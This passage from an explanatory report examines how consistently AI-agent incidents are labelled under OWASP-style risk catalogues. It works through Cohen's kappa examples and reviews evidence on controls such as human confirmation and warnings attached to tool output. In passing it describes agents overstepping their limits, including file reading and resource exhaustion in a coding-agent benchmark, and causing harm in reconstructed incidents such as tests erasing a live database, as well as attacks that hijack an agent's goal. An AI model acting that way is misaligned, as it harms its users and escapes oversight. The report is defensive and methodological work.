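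Counts by entry mean little if different people would file the same incident differently. The simplest measure is the share of incidents on which two people agree, but they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 incidents into goal hijack and tool misuse:

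| | Ben: goal hijack | Ben: tool misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: goal hijack | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Ana: tool misuse | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 of the 100 incidents, so Pₒ is 0.70. By chance, both would choose goal hijack in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and tool misuse in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so Pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, much lower than the raw agreement of 70%.

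Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category dominates. Wang and colleagues had a language model relabel the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the existing labels. The model's labels matched the existing ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases (92%), for a kappa of 0.68, and on the root cause in only 55 cases (76%), for a slightly higher kappa of 0.70. Most of the incidents had no attacker, so a match on that question was more likely to occur by chance than a match among nine root causes.

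*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, has a more extreme example. One model's agreement with human reviewers was 0.85 on file reading but −0.02 on resource exhaustion, largely because resource exhaustion was so rare that a few disagreements sharply lowered the score.

In the main labelling by Wang and colleagues, agreement between two models from different companies had a kappa between 0.65 and 0.88, depending on the question. Language models, at least, therefore seem to apply Wang and colleagues' categories fairly consistently.

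The studies that apply OWASP's lists to incidents have no comparable figure for agreement between independent human reviewers. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the second reviewer could see the first one's labels, so they rightly report no agreement statistic. Lambros and Wilson relied on one person to label the 1,200 incidents in their answer key. That person's initial judgement, made without seeing the models' answers, differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time. Lambros and Wilson also classified 46 agent incidents that OWASP had curated separately, and reproduced only 26% of OWASP's label assignments.

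These figures suggest that the language model list is hard to apply, though they don't measure agreement between two people. Lambros and Wilson note that a deepfake video spreading political disinformation fits three of the 20 candidates. They call the ranking robust because four other models did not improve on the original classifier. However, they judged all the models against the same person's answers, so this does not show that another person would produce the same ranking.

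They also compared the practitioners' ranking with the incident ranking using a version of kappa, which came to 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57). Because the interval includes zero, the two rankings may agree no more than they would by chance.

Overlapping entries can distort statistics even when analysts agree on the facts. Suppose 40 incidents fit only goal hijack, 25 fit only tool misuse and 35 fit both. An analyst who classifies each incident by how it began reports 75 hijacks and 25 cases of tool misuse, while one who classifies by the damage reports 40 hijacks and 60 cases of tool misuse. A company that switched from the first analyst to the second could think tool misuse had more than doubled.

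Kumar and colleagues avoid forcing that choice by allowing several labels per record, and 350 of their 451 matched records have more than one. The 964 labels average 2.14 per record, so the percentages for the ten entries add up to 214%. They advise using the labels to find similar cases and to check what a test covers, but warn against treating the counts as a measure of how common each risk is.

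### Whether catalogues make agents safer

The 2026 language model list passed 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP. Those downloads show demand but do not show whether readers then built safer systems. None of these studies of coverage, incidents or agreement compares teams that used a catalogue with teams that did not.

Some individual controls have better evidence behind them. In Wang and colleagues' reconstructions, none of the five models caused harm when a user had to confirm actions or when software tracked where data flowed. Checks that matched the text of an action were weaker because attackers could rephrase it. OWASP recommends human confirmation for risky actions, so a team that followed this advice would probably benefit. But the simulated user approved only what the task required and never got tired, and OWASP includes T10 because real reviewers get tired.

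Wang and colleagues also tried adding a warning after each tool's output. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence, such as tests that would erase the live database, reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%. To write the useful warning, someone has to discover that the tests and the live site share a database. A catalogue entry on tool misuse may prompt a team to look for such connections, but the team still has to find this one.

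A direct test of the catalogues would give comparable teams the same agent to build and the same amount of time for threat modelling. Some teams would use a catalogue and others only the four general questions. Outside testers would then count successful attacks and any damage the agents caused without being attacked. The teams would need equal time because an afternoon spent thinking about failures might improve an agent even without a catalogue.
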